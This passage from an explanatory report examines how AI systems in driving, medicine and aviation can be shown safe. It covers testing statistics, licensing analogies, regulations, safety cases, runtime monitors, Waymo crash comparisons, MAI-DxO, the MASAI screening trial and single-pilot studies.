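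Some systems can also be tested faster than they make decisions in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes one decision a day could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control system makes ten or more decisions a second, so meeting the same target would take over a million years. An AI component that answers occasional alarms is closer to the once-a-day system. However, Butler and Finelli warned that systems that decide less often usually take longer to make each decision, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

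Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the results then depend on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs are correct. A driving simulator also has to include the situations that kill people. If it leaves out one that occurs once in ten million miles and in which the car always causes a death, the car's real death rate is at least ten times the benchmark, and the simulator won't show this however many miles it runs.

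The third source of help is prior evidence. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer's prior confidence counts as b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ further hours of testing without a failure, the chance that the system survives another t hours is

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

The odds of running another t hours without failure are even when t equals b + t₀, where t₀ is the number of hours already tested without failure and b is the confidence held before testing, expressed in hours. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of another million hours without failure therefore has to start with b = 999,000. Testing supplies a thousandth of the confidence, and the rest has to come from knowledge of similar systems or of the methods used to build this one.

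### How people earn a licence

A driving test proves very little by itself. If it covers 15 miles without a crash, the zero-failure rule shows only that the learner crashes less than once in five miles. A lifetime of driving is also too short to show a low death rate. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, and it would take about 385 such lifetimes to cover the 300 million needed.

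Licensing authorities also require other kinds of evidence, especially from professionals. In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, and must pass written and practical tests and have a medical examination every 6 or 12 months, depending on age. Reactor operators first take a written examination and an operating test. After that, they take an operating test every year, and have a written examination and a medical check every two years. Surgeons operate under supervision for years before they work alone.

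During supervised practice, an instructor sees hesitations and near misses as well as failures, asks why the trainee did something, and can set a harder case the next day. Retesting catches people whose skills or health have declined. Most car drivers never take a second test, although Britain revokes the licence of a new driver who collects six penalty points within two years, and that driver has to pass again. People who drive or fly badly also risk prosecution, lawsuits and death.

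All this assumes that someone who passes has much the same abilities as the people who passed before. Hundreds of millions of licence holders have shown how a person who can park, merge and read signs will usually react when a child runs into the road, so the examiner doesn't have to test that reaction. In the formula, this means the examiner starts with a very large b.

Even for people, passing a test is imperfect evidence of safe performance. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, although they have passed the same kind of test. Many states respond by restricting new drivers' passengers and night driving until they have more experience.

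Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways in which such an argument can go wrong for software. The sample of earlier products may be too small, or the new product may differ from them in a way that nobody has noticed. They knew of no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. And if a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of succeeding again at

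(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After three successes that is only 80%. It takes 998 successes in a row to reach 99.9%.

A human driving test works because people who have the skills it tests usually also have the driving skills it doesn't test. Nobody can assume that the same skills go together in an AI. Language models can fail questions that people find easy, and a driving network may likewise park perfectly and still misread a truck crossing the road. Passing the human test is therefore weak evidence of how an AI will drive.

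If cars running one version of a company's driving software travel 300 million miles without a death, that record applies immediately to a new car running the same version, provided it has the same sensors and uses similar roads. One person's driving record is less direct evidence of how safely a new driver will drive.

### Why an update weakens old evidence

An operating record applies only to the version of the program that produced it. Engineers may introduce a new fault when they fix an old one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. In some large systems, engineers eventually reached a point where another fix was as likely to do harm as good.

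Even a small chance of a bad update matters. Suppose that an update leaves a car's death rate unchanged with a probability of 99%, but makes it 100 times as high with a probability of 1%. The expected death rate is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

times the old one. The company would have doubled the expected number of deaths with an update that is almost certainly harmless.

Frequent updates can also stop any version from building up a long record. If a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and gets new software every month, the data for each version can establish at best that its death rate is below one per 6.7 million miles, which is 15 times the benchmark rate. Engineers can keep more of the old evidence if they change one small part whose effects on the rest they understand, and rerun every past test. This is harder with a neural network because retraining can alter all of the weights.

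Pilots must train and pass a test on each new type of large aircraft they fly, but their earlier hours still count because the basic skills carry over. For AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan for which changes it will make to the AI component and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

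### Aviation's draft rules

Testing has the same limits for ordinary aircraft software. The industry's standard, DO-178, sets no failure probability for software. Developers instead trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test that code thoroughly. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators asked for a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted a method that could not show it either.

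Others later cited Littlewood and Strigini's work to argue that regulators were right not to require a proof that nobody can give. The two replied in 2011 that everyone should admit how limited the confidence in such a system is before it enters service. Whether the public accepts a less strict target in the early years is a political decision, and engineers should not disguise it as a technical one. Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed one failure in ten million demands, and the one for a proposed new reactor was allowed one in a billion.

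For a neural network even the tracing breaks down, since no line of code corresponds to recognising a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), has been writing rules to fill this gap. It sorts AI into levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 decides or acts under human oversight.
- Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention at the time.

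EASA wants applicants to define what the AI component is for and where it may operate. They have to show that the training data represent those conditions, and they have to test both normal and unusual cases and detect any decline in performance after deployment. They also have to show that the person's role is realistic, because EASA does not consider it enough to place someone in the loop. The amount of evidence required rises with the risk and with how much people rely on the output. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces.

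EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not systems that put an AI in sole charge. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3, including operations with no person present. Concept papers are guidance, but EASA has already applied its first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

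The industry standard is also late. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for machine learning in aircraft. The committee's 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on December 31, 2026. Work on systems that learn by trial and error is due in mid-2027.

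The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap builds on the agency's existing certification process and on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses. It can treat a frozen component much like other software because the component doesn't change between testing and flight.

### Rules for cars and for industry

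Road vehicles have more finished documents. None of those below sets a number of failure-free miles.

| Document | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, checks on data and a safety argument for AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, with independent assessment | Third edition in 2023; voluntary |
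| UN Regulation No. 157 | Tests and audits of systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways | In force since January 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Law since May 2024; the government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |

The UN regulation compares the car with a human driver one situation at a time. The regulation's guidance for when another vehicle cuts in models a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, that driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes start to work. If the modelled driver would have avoided the crash, the system should avoid it too.

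Testers can check this in an afternoon on a track, whereas a comparison of death rates takes years. But they can only check situations that somebody has written down. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules also put a broader regulation on automated driving on its agenda for June 2026. The draft requirements include a safety case and audits of the manufacturer.

Britain took its standard for self-driving vehicles from the law for human drivers, in which careless driving means falling below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Drunk and exhausted drivers don't meet that standard, so it is stricter than matching the average driver. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as all drivers, a company that relied on mileage alone would need 600 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles meet the standard, instead of 300 million to show that they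 match the average. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal law, and some states issue permits for driverless ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mostly after vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls.

For industry in general, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods to show that it has the required properties, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The third edition of IEC 61508, still a draft in 2025, draws on this work.

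The current edition of the standard shows how hard it is to quantify what good practice achieves. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the edition recommends statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4 software, while the IEC concedes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what following its practices proves about the finished system.

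### Safety cases

Several of these rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A regulator or independent assessor then looks for weak points.

Suppose the level in the storage tank rises dangerously once a year, and a developer claims that the tank will overflow no more than once in 20,000 years. That claim depends on three smaller ones: that the AI component misses at most one rise in 100, that the automatic trip fails at most once in 200 demands, and that the two fail independently. A test on 300 realistic alarms without a failure supports the first, and maintenance records may support the second. The assessor will probably concentrate on the third and ask whether the AI component and the trip read the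 same gauge.

Doubt about an assumption can outweigh everything else in the case. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to include it, which is to treat the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. If tests show a failure rate of one in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the tests match real conditions, the figure becomes

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01

or one in 100. More tests of the same kind would barely change it, while better evidence that the tests are realistic could improve it a great deal.

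A safety case can also be a mere formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a type with 30 years of service was safe. Because of that assumption, they stopped looking for evidence that it was not.

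### Runtime monitors

Engineers can greatly reduce how much they must prove about an AI by making the system's safety depend less on it. Dobbe argues that they should expect AI models to fail and examine the fail-safes most closely. One such fail-safe is a runtime monitor, a simple component that watches the AI and takes over when the AI leaves set limits.

Suppose the tank overflows at 10 metres, the level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute, and the valve takes ten minutes to close. The level can rise another 20 centimetres after the order to close. With another 10 centimetres allowed for gauge error, the monitor has to start closing the valve at 9.7 metres. The monitor makes a single comparison, so engineers can check it completely, which they can't do with the AI's network.

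The saving in evidence can be enormous. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a monitor achieves that rate and the AI leaves its limits no more than once in 100,000 hours. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

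Testers can support the first figure with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units would complete in about four months, and the second with 30,000 failure-free demands. Testing the AI alone to the same level would take 3 billion hours. The calculation holds only if the AI and the monitor fail independently, so the monitor needs its own sensors and power. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advised engineers to plan for this from the start by using few interacting parts and limiting them to simple failure interactions.

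A monitor also needs a limit that it can measure and a safe action to take. The tank has both. In a car, the monitor has to detect pedestrians, which may require another neural network. Braking to a stop is usually safe in a side street but can be dangerous on a freeway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. If engineers set the limits too tight, the monitor will interrupt the AI when nothing is wrong.

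An automatic system can also take over from a person who fails to act. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react, perhaps after blacking out in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

### Who answers for a failure

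A licence also identifies who is responsible if something goes wrong. Responsibility is less clear when an AI is in charge, and EASA tells regulators to ask applicants who remains responsible for the decisions of highly automated systems. Dobbe warns that the nearest operator may be blamed for a failure they had little control over.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

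Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes the company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving car responsible for how the car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat for the way it drives. The company can face fines or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Regulators need the rule on safety information because most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the company that wants approval.

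## Direct comparisons in driving, medicine and aviation

Developers write a safety case before a system enters service. Once the system is in use, researchers can compare its record with that of the people it replaces, if they count the same things for both. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for such a comparison. In medicine, the best evidence comes from simulated cases and a few large trials. Airliners still fly with two pilots, so researchers have used simulators to study whether automation could let one pilot sleep during the cruise.

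### Matching robotaxi crashes with human ones

Robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until 2025, that included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. People generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above roughly $1,000, and many don't report even those. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

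Waymo concentrates on more serious crashes, those that cause a reported injury, set off an airbag, or seriously injure or kill someone. It counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

Dense parts of a city tend to have more crashes, so Waymo weights human crash rates by where its own cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their average is 3. If robotaxis drive three quarters of their miles downtown, the fair human benchmark is 5.

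The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own cars' crashes and its own miles, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

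NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo corrects for this, which raises the estimated human injury crash rate by about 47% (1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47). It doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so if some of those also go unreported, those comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

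| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were 5.6 times too high. The correction for unreported crashes can't account for an error that large, since the reduction would still be 74% without it.

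Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the kind of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. Its advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method and the results for the first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists reductions of 85% in serious injuries and 96% in intersection crashes from that study. Waymo later put the reduction in injury crashes at 82% after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave the same figure after 220 million, although each total includes all earlier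 miles.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show with statistical significance whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do, so Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the zero-failure rule would not rule out a rate as high as one death per 90 million miles, slightly worse than the American average. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report.

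Limited evidence suggests that deaths have fallen too. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% of those expected from human drivers. This comparison relies on three crashes, so it is weak evidence against the fear that an AI's crashes might be fewer but deadlier. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests include only crashes that people had, so they can't show whether the software might cause new kinds.

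### An independent count, and another operator

Because Waymo analyses its own record, outside checks are valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did one for IIHS using crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of them to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

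Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76%. Its injury crash rate is 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own estimate, although IIHS used a different method and a much shorter record.

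The IIHS method is probably biased against Waymo, because it counts every Waymo crash that someone would reasonably have reported but only the human drivers' crashes that were actually reported. However, it depends on the researchers' judgement of short written crash descriptions, and they say that nobody could keep doing this by hand as fleets grow.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. People driving at the average rate for all four cities would have had about two crashes in that distance. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, which may explain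 part of the gap. But Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 2.7 times the one for Los Angeles, so any error in adjusting for location could have a large effect on the San Francisco result.

In the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although a common complaint is that robotaxis brake oddly and get hit from behind. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

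Nobody can calculate similar rates for Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, a General Motors company, and ten by Amazon's Zoox, but federal rules don't require companies to publish their mileage, and neither had done so. Without mileage, these counts don't show whether either company's safety record is good or bad.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. In a table of crash rates, this would count as a single injury crash for which another driver was partly responsible, but the table would not show that most human drivers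 would have known not to move the car.

### Objections to the robotaxi figures

Critics have raised several objections besides Waymo's role in analysing its own data. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits where the results apply, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human figures come from the same cities. Driving in snow isn't covered, since those cities get little of it. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones, and doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night.

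Empty robotaxis, which have nobody inside to get hurt, probably explain little of Waymo's 82% reduction in injuries. The reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, and it would be smaller if empty cars mattered much, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

Crash statistics leave out some harm, such as delays to emergency vehicles. The Verge Today mentions a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The data would include a crash in which another car hit a stopped Waymo, but not this delay. An analyst would need to count such delays separately from crashes, for both human drivers and robotaxis.

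Cheap robotaxis could also increase the amount of driving. Whether that leads to more injury crashes depends on how many robotaxi miles replace human driving. Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the human rate, so injury crashes fall if more than about 18% of its miles replace miles that average drivers would have driven. If nearly all its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, crashes would rise despite Waymo's lower rate. Miles that robotaxis drive empty also count against them in this calculation. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but total mileage is the wrong test because it doesn't show how much human driving was replaced.

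Factors other than the software also contribute to Waymo's record. Its cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, and they are newer than average. Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars explains little. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90% fewer than among drivers of recent models.

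### Which human driver to compare with

All the human crash rates above include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo defends using this average on the grounds that it shows how robotaxis change the current number of crashes. In simulations, the company also uses a stricter benchmark, a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. No crash rate exists for such a driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

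A rough estimate is still possible. If we remove impaired and inattentive driving from the average, the rate for the remaining drivers is

careful rate = average rate × (share of crashes left) / (share of miles left)

NHTSA's survey traced nearly half of driver-related crashes to drivers falling asleep or failing to notice something. If half of injury crashes happened during impaired or inattentive driving, and such driving made up 10% of miles, careful drivers' injury crash rate would be 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 of the average. Waymo's rate, at 0.18 of the average, would be about 68% lower than that. For careful drivers to match Waymo, about 84% of all injury crashes would have to happen during impaired or inattentive driving.

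*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) found that better perception and never being incapacitated would by themselves prevent only about a third of crashes. If so, careful drivers still have a large share of the remaining crashes, and Waymo's advantage can't come only from being sober and awake.

The right human baseline for a robotaxi depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare the robotaxi with the drivers it replaces, but Waymo says it has found no public data good enough for a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. A sober person choosing between driving home and hailing a robotaxi should compare it with a sober driver. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver makes sense for a licence, because no examiner would pass a learner for matching an average that includes drunk drivers.

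### Microsoft's simulated patients

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. Each case starts with limited information, and the system or doctor has to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. In one case, a patient kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, tested for vitamin C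 and diagnosed scurvy.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from the underlying models. The five-doctor arrangement also contributed.

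The choice of human baseline changes these results even more than it does for cars. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that the system was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians. Compared with doctors who can look things up, as doctors normally can, the system is right 2.3 times as often, and 1.7 times as often on the emergency cases.

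The doctors in the study were generalists working alone. In a hospital, specialists or teams would usually handle the hardest cases, and Microsoft tested neither. Its result therefore shows that the AI is much better than a lone generalist at cases a generalist would normally refer to someone else. The emergency cases are a fairer test because they are closer to ordinary work.

The simulation also leaves out much of that work. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and get worse while waiting for a result. A doctor can see that someone looks ill before asking anything. The benchmark adds up the cost of tests but not the pain or delay they cause, and it doesn't cover treatment. The journal cases all involve an unusual illness, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in somebody with a cold.

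Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Microsoft has not announced a start date.

### A trial in breast screening

Screening has stronger evidence because researchers have tested AI on real patients in randomized trials. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with the highest score went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious.

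| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Screening found 29% more cancers in that group, but this doesn't prove that the women were better off, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed later are a better test because they include the ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more), according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial gives good evidence that screening with AI misses few, if any, more cancers than the old arrangement, but it doesn't establish that screening with AI misses fewer.

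The MASAI trial tested one AI system in one Swedish region and did not measure deaths. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the AI on its own. For most women, the AI replaced the second radiologist.

### The work of the second pilot

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot sleep for long stretches of the cruise while the other flies with more help from automation, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots. The EASA project on the idea examined whether it would be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

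*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the findings together for the agency. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in full simulators of the Airbus A320 and A350. They then considered a list of situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked what the second pilot now contributes in each and whether a machine or a new procedure could replace that contribution.

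A second pilot's job includes noticing when the first is in trouble. In an older simulator study, one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated, and the other took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a colleague at this task. Cameras and heart monitors pick up some signs, but a colleague can also see that someone is sweating or making no sense, and can ask what is wrong. Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed would then wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

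The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. Nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot came back and they went through the decision together. Software can check predictable steps, such as whether the crew has shut down the right engine, but the researchers knew of no system that could check every decision.

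A sleeping pilot can't take over at once, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would typically have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask before no longer being able to act sensibly. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot flying alone also can't leave the seat. The experiments assumed stretches of two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

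Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone had a comfortable workload in normal conditions, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did without one. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

The report concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety, which is a weaker claim than saying single-pilot operations are less safe. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they plan to use, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems would work. AIN's *easa pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further.

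Aviation already accepts a limited form of single-pilot flying. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The other pilot is effectively alone during that time, but can wake the napping pilot.

### Why the answers differ between fields

Waymo chooses its roads and can withdraw from those its cars handle badly. The screening AI has an even narrower job, estimating the risk of one disease from one kind of image. The second pilot's job is open-ended, since it consists largely of noticing whatever has gone wrong, including with the other pilot. Diagnosis is also open-ended, and MAI-DxO did very well at it, but only in a simulation where every case had a known answer.

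Feedback also comes at very different speeds. When Waymo published its analysis of 170 million miles, its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. Average drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in that weekly mileage, and Waymo's cars have about three. If a bad update made the cars no better than average drivers, the company could notice within a week or two. A rise in deaths would take far longer to notice, because average drivers would have only about one death every six months at that mileage. The Swedish researchers had to wait about two years to learn which cancers screening had missed. In ordinary practice, a doctor may never hear about a wrong diagnosis, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere.

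Aviation has the least data of the three fields because serious emergencies during cruise are so rare. EASA also can't collect a record like Waymo's unless it first allows airlines to fly this way.

An average can also hide the most serious failures. Suppose MAI-DxO and doctors each keep their accuracy scores on 1,000 emergency patients, so the AI misdiagnoses 200 and the doctors 530. If 2% of the doctors' mistakes are fatal but 6% of the AI's are, about 11 of the doctors' patients die and 12 of the AI's. Microsoft's accuracy scores can't rule this out because they count every wrong diagnosis equally. Waymo's figures are more informative because they separate crashes by severity, although they still can't separate out deaths.

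Nothing goes wrong in the cruise on a typical flight, so almost any average would make one pilot look as good as two. Rutten and colleagues therefore examined rare emergencies one at a time. They considered a case in which a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport more useful as evidence than many hours of uneventful flying.

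## How operators come to trust AI too much or too little

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists could see which spots the AI had marked as suspicious, so the result depended partly on how much they relied on the AI. People who rely on an AI too much accept its errors, and those who rely on it too little reject its correct answers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both from older kinds of automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

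### What people base their trust on

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude in which someone expects a person or machine to help them reach a goal, even though the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust in automation is based on performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator might trust an AI that reads a tank's gauge because it has been right for a year, because they understand how it finds the needle, or because its maker designed it for this kind of gauge. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only about the year of correct readings can't tell whether the AI will read a new dial correctly.

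Lee and See use "calibration" for how well trust matches ability overall, and "resolution" for how much trust changes when ability changes. They also want trust to be specific, so that it differs between the automation's functions and from one moment to the next. Suppose an AI reads gauges correctly 99% of the time by day and 80% at night, and the operator always expects it to be right about 90% of the time. If half the readings come at night, that expectation nearly matches the AI's average accuracy, but it is too low by day and too high at night, when checking would help most.

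### Measuring trust by questionnaire and by behaviour

Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I can rely on this system", or infer it from how often people follow the AI's advice and check it. The two measures can disagree because reliance depends on more than trust. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to set it up, and one who distrusts it may be too busy to take over.

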